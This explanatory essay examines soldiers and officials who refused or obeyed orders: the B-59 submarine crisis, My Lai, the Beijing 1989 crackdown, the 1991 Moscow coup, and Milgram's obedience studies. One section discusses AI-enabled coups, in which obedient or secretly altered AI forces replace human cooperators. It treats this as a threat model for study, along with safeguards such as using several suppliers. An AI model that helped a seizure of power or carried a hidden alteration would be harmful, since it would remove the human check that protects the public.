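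Arkhipov's talk covers the same minutes on the bridge without mentioning any such order. He recalled 12 low passes and more than 300 shells. One to three seconds before the first burst, the aircraft switched on searchlights so bright that the captain could neither see nor give orders. By the time he could see again, the shots were clearly going past the boat. Otherwise, Arkhipov said, the captain might have instinctively ordered an emergency dive, and once they were under water nobody would have asked whether the aircraft had been aiming at them. He credited the delay to the glare and said nothing about his own part.

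### How far the accounts can be trusted

The National Security Archive thinks the talk implicitly confirms the story of the near-launch, which seems generous. Arkhipov began by angrily attacking the 1995 article, which he said was written to defame Soviet commanders, but he did not say which parts were false. He had reason to be discreet, because he was talking about a fellow officer who had since died. The captains' draft report of December 1962, which the Archive believes Arkhipov probably wrote, also leaves the incident out. Komarov doubts that written proof will ever appear. The navy routinely destroyed the pencilled logs in which crews noted everything, and Savitsky would hardly have let anyone record a breach of the nuclear rules in the clean copy.

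American deck logs confirm that B-59 surfaced on the evening of 27 October. Komarov gives the local time as about 20:50, when it was nearly 4 a.m. in Moscow. This difference may explain why Orlov and Arkhipov both remembered surfacing in the early morning. Orlov and Leonenko agree that Savitsky gave an order to prepare the nuclear torpedo and then withdrew it. According to the Archive, Viktor Mikhailov, who led a navigation team on B-59, also confirms the order.

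The witnesses disagree about when Savitsky ordered the nuclear torpedo prepared. The Harvard historian Serhii Plokhy used Leonenko's and Mikhailov's memoirs in his book *Nuclear Folly*. Peace News, a British pacifist paper, concludes from the book that both versions may be true, with Savitsky giving the order once under water and again on the surface. This does not fit the passage Komarov quotes from Leonenko, in which the underwater order was for ordinary torpedoes. Orlov's later memoir does not support Leonenko's account of events on the surface either. Orlov recalls being on the bridge when Savitsky had the Soviet flag raised and a protest signalled at once, with no attempt to dive.

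Each account also has a weakness. Shumkov did not believe that Orlov could have been close enough to hear the captain and Arkhipov, and Komarov doubts that an intercept officer would have been on the bridge. Leonenko and Mikhailov did not see what happened between Savitsky and Arkhipov there, and they published their memories ten years after the Havana conference had made Arkhipov famous. Still, Leonenko's story differs so much from Orlov's that he is unlikely to have copied it.

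An American account partly supports Leonenko's. Gary Slaughter, a signaller on the destroyer *Cony*, recalled that the aircraft had dropped blinding flares for its cameras and that his captain told him to signal an apology for the aircraft's behaviour. Slaughter could not have known what Savitsky was ordering, but his account matches the lamp signal that Arkhipov reportedly noticed.

Doubts about the whole story rest largely on the discipline of Soviet captains. Burr and Blanton wrote in 2002 that the other captains did not believe Savitsky would have given such an order. But Ketov, one of those captains, described the order himself ten years later. Soviet discipline also had limits that day. Komarov recounts that on the morning of 27 October, Soviet air-defence crews in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without an order from Moscow, killing its pilot.

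Komarov writes that Arkhipov stayed composed and defused the situation, and he allows that Savitsky may have ordered tubes 1 and 2 prepared in the heat of the moment. Later in the book he dismisses as a legend the claim that Arkhipov overruled a decision to launch. These positions are compatible because a torpedo can be prepared without being fired. Someone would still have had to aim it and give the command to fire, and on B-130 the officer guarding the weapon had objected at the preparation stage. The best-supported reading is that Arkhipov helped to stop preparations that could have led to a launch.

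A launch might well have started a nuclear war. The American aircraft carriers had nuclear depth charges, and Burr and Blanton say the United States would have answered a nuclear torpedo with nuclear weapons. It is harder to say what would have happened next. Kennedy did not retaliate for the loss of the U-2, but he would have found it much harder to overlook a nuclear attack that destroyed a carrier group.

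### Did three officers have to agree?

The claim that made Arkhipov famous came out of the Havana conference in October 2002. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers* reported from the conference that only "the intervention of a third officer" had prevented an attack, and quoted Blanton's remark that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world". Retellings turned this intervention into a rule requiring other officers' consent. Peace News says that Savitsky needed the consent of both Arkhipov and Maslennikov. The National Interest's *This One Soviet Submarine Nearly Started World War III* says that the consent of the captain and the political officer would normally have been enough, but Arkhipov's presence gave him a say as well. Savranskaya, who knows the Soviet side better than most, also said in 2022 that two other officers would have had to confirm an order from Savitsky.

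No published document contains a rule that three officers had to consent before the torpedo was fired. The clause that Arkhipov quoted concerns conventional weapons and does not mention a second or third officer. The oral instructions that the Archive describes were addressed to the captains. Orlov, the source of the story, says only that Savitsky consulted the other two officers. Under Shumkov's procedure, the political officer checked that a message from Moscow had been decoded correctly, but he had no vote on whether to fire. Perhaps someone later misremembered that check as a rule about consent. The Soviet navy may also have had such a rule that remains secret, since Russia has not released its files on the submarine mission.

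Savitsky's behavior does not settle whether he needed the other officers' consent. In both Orlov's and Leonenko's accounts, he ordered the torpedo prepared before he heard from Arkhipov, as if he needed nobody's permission, but a consent rule might have applied only to firing it. Even if the rule existed, requiring three men to agree would have protected B-59 less than it might seem. All three were breathing the same foul air and none could reach Moscow, so they were liable to make the same mistake.

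Arkhipov's rank would not have given him a veto either. He and Savitsky were both captains of the second rank, and Savitsky commanded the boat. Peace News wrongly calls Arkhipov the commander of all four submarines. The brigade had a separate commander, and Arkhipov was its chief of staff. He certainly had influence, and that senior post strengthened it. Komarov describes him as the senior man on board, while Blanton, writing ten years after his remark in Havana, calls him a "peer officer" under whose influence the captain calmed down. Leonenko says Arkhipov cancelled the dive outright, which sounds like an order from a superior, but shouted advice may have sounded much like a shouted order in the noise on the bridge.

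### A captain who could be talked round

If Savitsky had the power to order the torpedo ready and Arkhipov had no veto, the outcome depended on Savitsky changing his mind. In Orlov's account, Savitsky consulted his colleagues, and in Ketov's, he came back to the bridge when Arkhipov called. A more stubborn captain, or one who took disagreement for cowardice, might have gone below and carried on with the order. Arkhipov usually gets the credit for dissenting, but Savitsky deserves some for listening to him while tired and frightened.

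Arkhipov could also point to a ship flashing its lamp, which Savitsky could turn round and see for himself instead of taking Arkhipov's word against his own judgment. The lamp was easier to interpret than the explosions had been, because a practice charge beside the hull sounded like an attack. According to Leonenko and Ketov, the jam in the hatch gave Arkhipov time to point this out. If the signalman had got down quickly, Savitsky would have been inside the boat, where he could not see the lamp.

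The same openness would have helped anyone arguing for a launch. The National Interest says that Maslennikov agreed with Savitsky's order, though Orlov mentions him only as one of the two men consulted. If he did agree, Savitsky heard advice both for and against launching and happened to follow the better advice. Savitsky also took a risk by believing the Americans' lamp signal. They meant it, but an enemy who wanted to keep B-59 on the surface as an easy target could have sent the same friendly signal, and a captain who trusted it would have lost his boat.

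Arkhipov's presence on B-59 was partly a matter of luck. Orlov mentions that officers of the brigade's headquarters travelled on the boats, so a staff officer's presence was to be expected. But nothing suggests that anyone put Arkhipov on B-59 to restrain Savitsky or guard the torpedo. He could as easily have sailed with Ketov on B-4, which the Americans never forced to the surface.

Two other submarines surfaced under pursuit that week, B-130 on 30 October and B-36 the next day. Neither used its nuclear torpedo, although Arkhipov was not aboard, so restraint did not always depend on him. Shumkov had his own reasons for holding back, and by then Moscow and Washington had settled the worst of the crisis. Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, nevertheless concludes that failing equipment and poor communications might more than once have led captains to consider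 using nuclear weapons.

Burr and Blanton report that Orlov himself thought the greater danger was an accident caused by exhausted men handling failing machinery. The American naval historian Joseph Bouchard agreed, giving the example of a torpedo launched by mistake. Arkhipov could not have prevented such a launch, because there would have been no decision for him to argue against.

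## Soldiers ordered to kill civilians or to hold power: My Lai, Beijing and Moscow

Petrov and Arkhipov were dealing with mistakes, but a superior who gives an illegitimate order may know exactly what it will do. Refusals saved a few villagers at My Lai in 1968, failed to keep the army out of central Beijing in 1989, and helped end a coup in Moscow in 1991. The leaders in Moscow could not easily do without the soldiers who refused, and nothing suggests that these soldiers were braver than those at My Lai or in Beijing.

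### My Lai, 1968

On 16 March 1968 about 100 men of Charlie Company, an American infantry unit, entered the South Vietnamese village of My Lai expecting to fight a Viet Cong battalion. They met no resistance. Over the next few hours they killed hundreds of unarmed people, mostly women, children and old men. The US Army estimated that 347 died. The Vietnamese memorial lists 504, including people another company killed in a nearby hamlet.

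Lieutenant William Calley, who led one of the platoons, had villagers herded to a drainage ditch and told his men to shoot them. Private Paul Meadlo fired alongside him, in tears by some accounts. Robert Maples refused to turn his machine gun on the people in the ditch, and James Dursi and Harry Stanley also refused to fire. Michael Bernhardt, elsewhere in the village, took no part. No one knows exactly how many men fired and how many held back, partly because a soldier could avoid shooting without telling anyone. The open refusals did not save the people in the ditch, because Calley and a few others were enough to kill them.

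Hugh Thompson, a 24-year-old helicopter pilot, saved some people. He and his crew chief, Glenn Andreotta, and gunner, Lawrence Colburn, were flying low over the village to find the enemy. They marked wounded civilians with smoke so that soldiers would help them, then watched soldiers kill people they had marked. Thompson landed at the ditch and argued with Calley, without success. Later he saw soldiers advancing on villagers who were hiding in a bunker. He landed between them, told his crew to shoot the Americans if they fired on the villagers, and went to coax the villagers out. He asked the pilots of the accompanying gunships to help, and they flew roughly a dozen people to safety. Andreotta then pulled a living child out of the ditch. Back at base, Thompson reported the killing, and the commander of the operation radioed the troops to stop.

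Nobody had ordered Thompson to kill anyone, though writers often group him with the soldiers who refused. He came from a separate unit, could see much more of the village than the men on the ground, and had guns to back up what he said. He also had not spent weeks with a company that was losing men to mines and booby traps. Maples and Dursi could only choose whether to fire their own weapons. Their refusals show that a frightened soldier could recognise the order as wrong. Thompson's success also depended on being an outsider with the means to intervene and a superior to tell.

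The Army did not punish the men who refused, and it punished few of those who complied. It charged about two dozen officers and men with taking part in the massacre or covering it up, but the courts convicted only Calley. One jury acquitted Sergeant Charles Hutto, whose lawyer argued that he had been following orders. Many others had already left the Army and could no longer be court-martialed. Thompson received a medal for a rescue under crossfire, though there had been no crossfire, and he threw the medal away. When he testified to Congress, the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee said that Thompson was the one who deserved punishment. The Army gave him and his crew a proper award in 1998, thirty years after the massacre, when Andreotta was already dead.

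### When obeying an order is no defence

Calley said his captain, Ernest Medina, had ordered him to kill everyone in the village, which Medina denied. The military judge told the jury that an order to kill unresisting captives would have been illegal. He said obeying it could still excuse Calley, unless Calley knew it was illegal or "a man of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. In March 1971 the jury convicted him of murdering at least 22 people and sentenced him to life. President Nixon had him moved to house arrest within days, and the Army twice cut the sentence. He spent about three and a half years in confinement, mostly in his own quarters.

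Calley's lawyers argued on appeal that the test was unfair to a soldier of less than ordinary intelligence, and that a soldier should be liable for obeying an illegal order only if its illegality would have been obvious to even the dullest soldier. The Court of Military Appeals rejected the appeal in 1973. According to the leading opinion, the wording of the test made no difference in this case because nobody could have thought it lawful to shoot captive infants. One judge dissented because he thought soldiers under fire needed the more lenient test, since they must often obey without stopping to reason.

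The American military's current rule keeps the test from Calley's trial. Under Rule 916(d) of the *Manual for Courts-Martial*, acting on orders is a defence unless the accused knew they were unlawful or a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known. Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, starts from the opposite presumption. An order is no defence unless three conditions all hold: the accused had a legal duty to obey it, the accused did not know it was unlawful, and it was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful. The United States has not joined the treaty, but Calley's defence would have failed under either rule.

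Soldiers who refuse an order also take a legal risk. Under the American manual, an order to carry out a military duty is presumed lawful, and a subordinate disobeys it at his peril. The presumption does not cover a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime. Other orders look ordinary at the time, but a court might later find them unlawful. A soldier who obeys such an order is usually safe, while one who refuses faces punishment unless a judge agrees that it was unlawful. A careful soldier in doubt will therefore obey. The law is designed to produce this result, because an army could not function if everyone acted on their doubts.

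This gap is serious when someone is trying to seize power. Shooting captives is plainly criminal, but a coup can consist largely of orders that sound routine, such as driving to the capital, guarding a television station or closing a bridge. Seizing power is not in itself a crime under the Rome Statute. Most of the orders that soldiers received in Beijing and Moscow sounded routine at first, and the law would have been little help to an officer there deciding whether to refuse.

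### The American dispute over illegal orders

In November 2025 six Democratic members of Congress, all of whom had served in the military or intelligence services, published a video telling American troops, "you can refuse illegal orders". They did not say which orders they meant. At the time, officials and allies were questioning the legality of military strikes on suspected drug traffickers at sea, and courts were hearing challenges to President Trump's use of the National Guard in American cities (Cole, 2026, *Appeals court appears poised to reject Hegseth's bid to punish Mark Kelly*).

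Trump called the video seditious behaviour, "punishable by DEATH". He later told Fox News that he was not threatening death but thought the lawmakers were in serious trouble, according to the Czech broadcaster ČT24's *Soudce zablokoval snahu Pentagonu degradovat Kellyho kvůli videovzkazu vojákům*. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, argued that the video "sows doubt and confusion" and so endangered troops. In a post reprinted in Comic Sands' *Mark Kelly Speaks Out In Blistering Video*, he said he could act against only one of the six, Senator Mark Kelly, who is still subject to military law because he is a retired Navy captain. The others had left the services without retired status or had worked for the CIA.

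Hegseth censured Kelly and began proceedings that could reduce his retired rank and pay. Kelly sued in January 2026. The following month, a grand jury in Washington declined to indict the lawmakers. Two days later, the federal judge Richard Leon ruled that Hegseth was punishing speech that the First Amendment protects (Cole, 2026, *Judge says Pete Hegseth is unlawfully retaliating against Sen. Mark Kelly*). Leon based his ruling on Kelly's retired status. Courts allow the military to restrict what serving members say, but he found that none had extended those limits to retirees.

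The government appealed, and three judges heard the case on 7 May. Law&Crime's *Astounded judges force DOJ lawyer to concede that Sen. Kelly never said 'disobey lawful orders'* reports that the government's lawyer agreed Kelly had not used those words, but said Hegseth had inferred from a pattern of public statements that Kelly meant to encourage disobedience. Two of the judges were openly sceptical and pointed out that military academies teach the duty to disobey unlawful orders. The third, according to Cole, seemed at least somewhat sympathetic to the government. RadarOnline's *Pete Hegseth Blocked From Punishing Mark Kelly Over Military Speech* (2026) reports that in mid-September 2026 Leon's injunction still prevented Hegseth from enforcing the censure or continuing the proceedings. The lawsuit was still open at that time.

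The courts are therefore deciding what a retired officer may say, and the rule on illegal orders is not in question. The two sides disagree about how a general reminder of that rule affects the people who hear it. Kelly's supporters regard it as a lesson every cadet has already had. In signal detection terms, Hegseth's worry is that the reminder makes troops readier to refuse without making them better at telling lawful orders from unlawful ones, so they also refuse more lawful orders. Neither side has produced evidence of how the video affected anyone's behaviour.

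### Beijing, 1989: a general steps aside

By mid-May 1989 students had occupied Tiananmen Square for weeks, and Deng Xiaoping, China's paramount leader, had decided on martial law. On 18 May the army summoned Major General Xu Qinxian from the hospital where he was being treated for a kidney stone. Xu commanded the 38th Group Army, an elite force based about 90 miles from the capital. He became famous for refusing to enforce martial law.

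The best evidence of what Xu said is a six-hour video of his secret court-martial, which first appeared on 25 November 2025, according to Human Rights in China's *Trial Transcript of General Xu Qinxian* (2025). The video dates the trial to 17 March 1990, according to Small Wars Journal's *Leaked Top Secret PLA Court-Martial* (2025). Nobody has said publicly who leaked it, so the chain of custody is unknown. The historian Wu Renhua, who posted one of the copies, told The New York Times for *The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square* (2025) that he got it from a source he trusted and had checked its details. Two other historians of the protests, Jeremy Brown and Timothy Brook, saw no reason to doubt it. The footage is very probably genuine, but the people in it may not have told the truth, since the prosecutors wanted a conviction and Xu wanted a light sentence.

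*The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025), an abridged English transcript from Human Rights in China, records that Xu was to send 15,000 men to Beijing by 20 May, with weapons, ammunition and 200 to 300 armoured vehicles. He asked what "other weapons" meant and learned that it meant heavy machine guns. He then objected that the protests were a political matter and the police could handle them. If the leaders had to use the army, he said, they should keep it in the suburbs as a deterrent. He argued that the lines were clear in battle, but here good and bad people were mixed together, and a commander who carried out the task badly would be a sinner in history. He suggested that the top party and government bodies discuss the matter, and perhaps also the legislature, the National People's Congress.

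Xu's superiors insisted that he at least pass the order on. He telephoned it to his army's political commissar, adding that he disagreed with it and would not take command. Xu told the court that the unit should carry out the order but that he was unwilling to take part. His lawyer called this "passive non-execution" and contrasted it with obstructing the troops or inciting them to rebel. Although Xu commanded an army, he had the same limited power as the men at My Lai who would not fire. He could refuse to take part, but he did not try to stop anyone else.

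Even that refusal was less firm than the legend suggests. Torigian (2026), in *Obedience, Ambiguity, and Punishment*, points out that fellow officers persuaded Xu to comply the next day and that he began issuing instructions for the move. But Yang Shangkun, who ran the army's day-to-day affairs for Deng, had decided the night before to remove him. At his trial Xu denied that he had "refused" at all. He testified that he had only said a written order would be better, because his memory was poor, and had accepted that one could follow later, though retellings often say he demanded one.

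Xu had good reason to play down his defiance at his trial, so the legend may be closer to the truth than his testimony suggests. He spoke more boldly when he was free. *Tales of Army Discord Show Tiananmen Square in a New Light* (Jacobs and Buckley, 2014) quotes him as telling the historian Yang Jisheng, "I'd rather be beheaded than be a criminal in the eyes of history". But his army did receive the order, and the court also had testimony from his superiors.

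It is also unclear whether Xu broke the rules. He relied on a 1980 party document that required members to carry out decisions they disagreed with, except in extreme emergencies where doing so would immediately cause serious consequences. Torigian thinks he kept to its spirit in certain ways. His mention of the legislature was more dangerous, because the party insists that it commands the army, and some moderates hoped the legislature would meet and halt the crackdown. Torigian suspects that Xu proposed consulting the legislature, but doubts that he claimed the army answered to it rather than to the party. The court sentenced him to five years in prison.

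### What Xu's refusal changed

The 38th Army set out for Beijing on 20 May without Xu, but residents blocked its way. In several parts of the city, crowds surrounded the convoys for days, brought the soldiers food and pleaded with them. The commanders worried about their men's loyalty and withdrew them. The civilians delayed the operation by two weeks, longer than any general did. On the night of 3 June the army came back with orders to take the square by any means. The 38th, under a new commander, became notorious for shooting both people who resisted and bystanders. Soldiers killed hundreds of people that night, and by some estimates thousands.

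Xu's refusal may have made things worse. Documents and interviews that Jacobs and Buckley draw on suggest that it increased the leaders' fear of a split in the army and led party elders to mobilise between 180,000 and 250,000 troops. The 38th's officers had to gather to condemn their old commander and promise complete obedience. An officer in another army took extra ammunition because he feared having to fight the 38th. Under such suspicion, the 38th had a strong motive to prove its loyalty, though nobody has shown that this explains its violence.

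Xu Feng, who commanded the 116th Division of the 39th Army, refused more quietly. According to Li Xiaoming, a radar operator in the division, Xu learned of the bloodshed on the night of 3 June, kept his troops in the eastern suburbs and pretended that the radio had broken. Headquarters kept calling to ask where the division was. His men shot nobody. Because Xu never openly disobeyed, his superiors had no open refusal to respond to until the night was over, but other commanders also had no example to follow. His pretence protected the people his own division would have met and did not affect the rest of the operation.

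Some of the soldiers in Beijing fired without a clear order, and a soldier's ability to refuse orders is no safeguard against comrades who do that. Wu Renhua told Jacobs and Buckley that the leaders approved live fire at about 9:30 or 10 p.m. The instruction was passed on by word of mouth, gave no guidance on when or how to shoot, and probably did not reach every unit. A man riding with the 38th recalled that nobody told the soldiers to fire. He said they were frightened and angry, and shot first into the air and then into the crowd. It is also uncertain what Medina said before My Lai.

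Xi Jinping has told officers that the party survived 1989 because "not a single soldier was swayed by the enemy", a claim that Xu's trial contradicts. Torigian notes that Xi has also said the Soviet Union collapsed because its leaders lost control of their ideology and their army.

### Moscow, August 1991: nobody will go first

On 19 August 1991 senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, and the head of the KGB, Vladimir Kryuchkov, announced that they were taking power. They had confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home in Crimea. Tanks and paratroopers entered Moscow. Two months earlier, Russian voters had elected Boris Yeltsin president of the Russian republic. Men from the KGB's special unit, Alpha, were waiting near his country house that morning, but the plotters did not arrest him. Yeltsin drove to the Russian parliament building, known as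 the White House, climbed on a tank and declared the takeover illegal. Tens of thousands of people gathered to protect the building.

Some soldiers changed sides openly. Major Sergei Yevdokimov, an officer in a tank battalion that had entered Moscow with the Taman Division, agreed to let the parliament use a few of his tanks. Most senior officers were more cautious. Pavel Grachev, the commander of the airborne forces, helped plan an assault while keeping in touch with Yeltsin's side. One of his generals, Alexander Lebed, brought paratroopers to the parliament under orders that left both sides unsure whom he was protecting, and later withdrew them.

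The plotters planned to attack the parliament building in the early hours of 21 August. Alpha was to lead the assault, with paratroopers and interior ministry troops clearing a way through the crowd. Lebed, who had seen the barricades, warned that an assault would cause great bloodshed. Alpha's officers looked over the building and thought they could take it only by killing many civilians, and they told their commander they would not go. Boris Gromov, a deputy interior minister, kept his troops back, and Grachev's paratroopers did not move either. Three young men died that night when protesters tried to stop a column of armoured vehicles near the parliament. The assault never began. In the morning Yazov ordered the troops out of Moscow, and the coup was over within hours.

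Many of the officers did not want to shoot fellow citizens. They also remembered being blamed for earlier violence. In January 1991 Alpha had led the seizure of the television tower in Vilnius, Lithuania, where 14 civilians and one of its own officers died, and Gorbachev then denied ordering it. An officer asked to do the same in Moscow could expect the politicians to disown him if things went wrong. He might also be tried for treason whichever side he chose, because both Yeltsin and the plotters claimed to be the lawful authority. Waiting was the safest course, and it incidentally defeated the coup.

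The Moscow accounts come largely from the officers themselves, who had good reason to present caution as principle once Yeltsin had won. Several men later claimed to have been the one who stopped the assault, and the officers' defiance was probably somewhat less than they claimed. Xu was testifying before judges who could add years to his sentence, so he probably understated his defiance somewhat.

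The coup also failed for reasons other than refusal. The plotters had left Yeltsin free and able to reach the public, and they appeared nervous at a televised press conference. Yazov was reluctant to shed blood. Accounts differ on how firm the order to attack ever was, and a more determined leadership might have found someone willing to carry it out. But an assault was the plotters' best remaining chance of removing Yeltsin, and they lost it because the units they had chosen would not go. Their hesitation did much to end the coup on 21 August, though the coup might have failed later anyway.

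### Why Beijing could replace its refusers and Moscow could not

The most important difference between Beijing and Moscow was how many other troops the leaders could use in place of those who refused, and how much time they had to find them. Deng had two weeks and could bring in armies from across the country. The plotters in Moscow had one night and few units trained to storm a building, and the crowd was growing.

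Refusal is less likely to stop an operation when more units are available, even if the soldiers are equally conscientious. Suppose an operation needs three willing units, and each unit has an even chance of refusing, whatever the others do. If only three units are available, the operation fails if any of them refuses, which happens about 88% of the time. If ten are available, it fails only when eight or more refuse, which happens about 5% of the time.

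Each commander's decision depends on what he expects the others to do. If he refuses alone, he risks prison and changes nothing, but he is fairly safe if many others refuse too. In Moscow the commanders met, telephoned one another and could see that nobody was eager to start. In Beijing the leaders made such coordination difficult. Wu Renhua told The New York Times that the army may have summoned generals one at a time to stop them sharing their doubts. After Xu objected, senior leaders cut off his contact with his officers. They also disconnected many of the "red phones" that top officials used to speak to one another, according to Zhang Gang, a former party researcher whom Jacobs and Buckley interviewed. Zhang helped to circulate a petition in which seven senior commanders asked the leadership to withdraw the troops, but people at the time could not tell whether it was authentic.

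Officers in Moscow could also obey Yeltsin, who had won an election and was giving his own orders. In Beijing the obvious rival was Zhao Ziyang, the party's general secretary, who would not enforce martial law. But he accepted Deng's right to decide on it, as Torigian explains, and offered no alternative command. So Xu could only say that he disagreed, while an officer who refused in Moscow could say that he was obeying the elected president.

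### Do rulers still need people to obey them?

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn in a Forethought paper that AI workers could free a would-be dictator from needing willing soldiers and officials. How much that would matter depends on how far such people restrain rulers now. The paper also argues that after a coup, strikes and civil disobedience would lose their force because machines could replace the strikers, and that the new ruler could later discard even the people who had supported the takeover.

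Moscow fits this argument well. A force of machines that obeyed whoever held the defence ministry would not have hesitated, as the soldiers did, over memories of Vilnius, fear of a treason trial or doubt about who would win. My Lai and Beijing fit it much less well, because most of the soldiers there obeyed and the killing went ahead. Laboratory experiments on obedience also weaken the argument, as does the paper's own remark that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out. If a few battalions are enough, a plotter has only ever needed a small group of soldiers to consent and the rest to hesitate.

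The reply does not refute the argument, because a small group still has to agree, and in Moscow it did not. The argument also doesn't require soldiers to be especially moral. The officers in Moscow held back for a mixture of decent, selfish and professional reasons, all of which obstructed the plotters. The need for cooperators is best understood as an obstacle to rulers, which is small when they attack people whom their soldiers fear or despise, and large when their right to rule is in doubt. Machines that simply obeyed would almost eliminate this obstacle in either case.

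Engineers could instead build machines that refuse illegitimate orders. Davidson and his co-authors expect considerable pressure for military AI to follow the law, and they recommend rules requiring it. For manifestly unlawful orders, this might work better than relying on people. If Charlie Company had consisted of machines that reliably refused to fire on captives, nobody would have died in the ditch. Orders that help someone take power are harder to screen. In Moscow, officers had to decide which of two presidents to obey, and they stalled. A designer could program a machine to stand still whenever authority is in dispute, but an enemy could then disable an army by staging a dispute.

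Machines would also refuse in a different pattern from soldiers. Maples refused while Meadlo fired, and Xu Feng hid while other commanders advanced, because each man had his own conscience and fears. Identical copies of one AI system would tend to act alike, so a force of them might all refuse or all obey. Whoever trained the system, or secretly altered it, would in effect decide for all of them in advance. Forethought's paper therefore recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers and prevent any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup. Using several suppliers would restore some of the variety found in human armies, provided their systems did not all have the same flaw.

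## People who did not refuse: obedience experiments and trust in machines

Most of the soldiers at My Lai and in Beijing obeyed. Fear and anger explain some of that, but people in no danger have also carried out orders they believed were hurting someone. Psychologists began measuring how often this happens in the early 1960s. In their experiments, the share of people who obeyed has ranged from nearly all to none, depending on who else is in the room and what the person can check. People defer to machines in much the same way, and in 2003 and 2026 American forces acted on machine errors that the people in charge had accepted.

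### Milgram's experiment

Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, advertised for men to take part in a study of memory and paid them $4.50 each. Each volunteer met a second man who seemed to be another volunteer but worked for Milgram. A rigged draw made the real volunteer the "teacher" and the other man the "learner". An experimenter in a grey coat strapped the learner into a chair in the next room and fixed an electrode to his wrist. The teacher then tested him on pairs of words. For each wrong answer, the teacher pressed a switch that seemed to give the learner an electric shock, moving up one switch each time. The machine had 30 switches, from 15 to 450 volts, labelled from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock" and finally "XXX". The learner felt nothing, but each teacher had received a real shock of 45 volts as a sample.

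In *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), Milgram reported results for 40 men who acted as teachers. The learner pounded on the wall at 300 volts, and after 315 volts he fell silent. Whenever a teacher hesitated, the experimenter used up to four set phrases, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on." He made no threats, and the men knew they could keep the money whatever happened. All 40 went to at least 300 volts, and 26 went to 450. Milgram had described the experiment to 14 Yale students beforehand, and none of them expected more than 3 people in 100 to go that far.

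Many of the men who obeyed to the end sweated, stammered and asked to stop. They argued with the experimenter and then pressed the next switch, so a person who objects to an order may still carry it out. Because the sample was small, the true rate of full obedience among such men could plausibly have been from about 50% to 78%.

The experiment also measured only how often people refuse orders they should refuse, but a safeguard's value depends on how often they refuse legitimate orders too. Once the learner protested, the teacher should have refused every order to continue, so a man who refused all orders from anyone would have had a perfect score. Milgram's figures therefore can't show whether the 14 who stopped were better judges of orders or just less willing to take them.

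### What made people stop

Milgram ran more than 20 versions of the experiment, most of which he described in his 1974 book *Obedience to Authority*. Small changes in the setup had large effects on obedience.

| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner in the next room shouts protests and mentions a heart condition | 26 of 40 |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves and gives orders by telephone | 9 of 40 |
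| Two fellow teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Two experimenters give opposite orders | 0 of 20 |
| Another person presses the switches | 37 of 40 |

In the version with rebelling peers, three teachers shared the work, and two of them were actors. One actor refused to continue at 150 volts and the other at 210, and each went to sit elsewhere in the room. The experimenter told the remaining man to carry on alone, and 36 of 40 stopped before the end. Most of those who stopped said they would have done so without the others' example. Many of them must have been wrong, since only 14 in 40 stopped when nobody set an example. The actors showed that a person could refuse and that nothing terrible followed, though they gave no new facts about the learner. The commanders in Moscow learned roughly the same thing about refusing from one another in August 1991.

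The version with two experimenters resembles Moscow even more closely. At 150 volts the learner demanded to be let out. One experimenter said to stop and the other said to go on. Of the 20 volunteers, 18 stopped at that point, one had already stopped and one gave a single further shock. Some tried to work out which experimenter was senior, much as Soviet officers had to choose between two presidents. The result suggests that people who obey a united authority may readily take the harmless course when that authority is divided. It is weak evidence about conscience, because the volunteers had an official instruction to stop.

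When the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, some teachers pressed the lowest switch and lied to him that they were raising the voltage. Xu Feng used the same quieter form of refusal when he pretended his radio had broken.

The last version in the table is the most relevant to automation. The volunteer did a minor part of the memory test while an actor pressed the switches, and 37 of 40 volunteers stayed until the end. Someone who approves an AI agent's requests is in a similar position, because the agent performs the act and the person only lets it continue. Nobody has shown that approvers would comply at the same rate, but the result is a reason to doubt that they will feel responsible enough to object.

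### Later replications, and whether the volunteers believed it

Modern ethics rules prevent researchers from repeating Milgram's whole procedure, so Jerry Burger, an American psychologist, repeated only part of it in *Replicating Milgram* (2009). In Milgram's data, 79% of those who continued past 150 volts continued to the end, so Burger stopped everyone at that point and counted the people who were ready to go on. There were 28 of 40, compared with 33 of 40 in Milgram's comparable version. In a similar Polish experiment, published by Dariusz Doliński and colleagues in 2017, 72 of 80 people pressed the last of ten switches. In France, Jean-Léon Beauvois and colleagues staged the experiment as a television game show, with a presenter in place of the scientist, and about four in five contestants gave the highest shock.

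Burger also tested whether seeing someone else refuse would make people more likely to refuse. His volunteers watched an actor refuse at 90 volts and then took over from him. Of the 30 volunteers, 19 were still ready to go on past 150 volts, a share hardly lower than without the actor. Milgram had used two actors, who quit after the learner had begun demanding his release. Those demands probably made their refusal look more reasonable, whereas one person who objects early may simply seem squeamish.

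Critics have long suspected that many of Milgram's volunteers saw through the deception. Martin Orne and Charles Holland argued in 1968 that people could guess that a respectable university would not let anyone come to harm. In Milgram's follow-up questionnaire, 56% said they had fully believed the learner was getting painful shocks, and another 24% had some doubts but thought he probably was. In *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (2020), Gina Perry and colleagues used an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant Taketo Murata to show that in 18 of 23 versions of the experiment, volunteers who fully believed in the shocks stopped earlier on average than the rest. Perry also listened to the recordings and found that the experimenter often pressed people well beyond the four set phrases.

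These findings probably mean that 65% is too high an estimate of obedience among people who were sure they were hurting someone. But a man who had gone to 450 volts had a good reason to say later that he never believed the shocks were real. Charles Sheridan and Richard King avoided this problem in 1972 by having students give real shocks to a puppy they could see. Of 26 students, 20 went to the end. Disbelief cannot explain this result, though the study was small and the victim was an animal.

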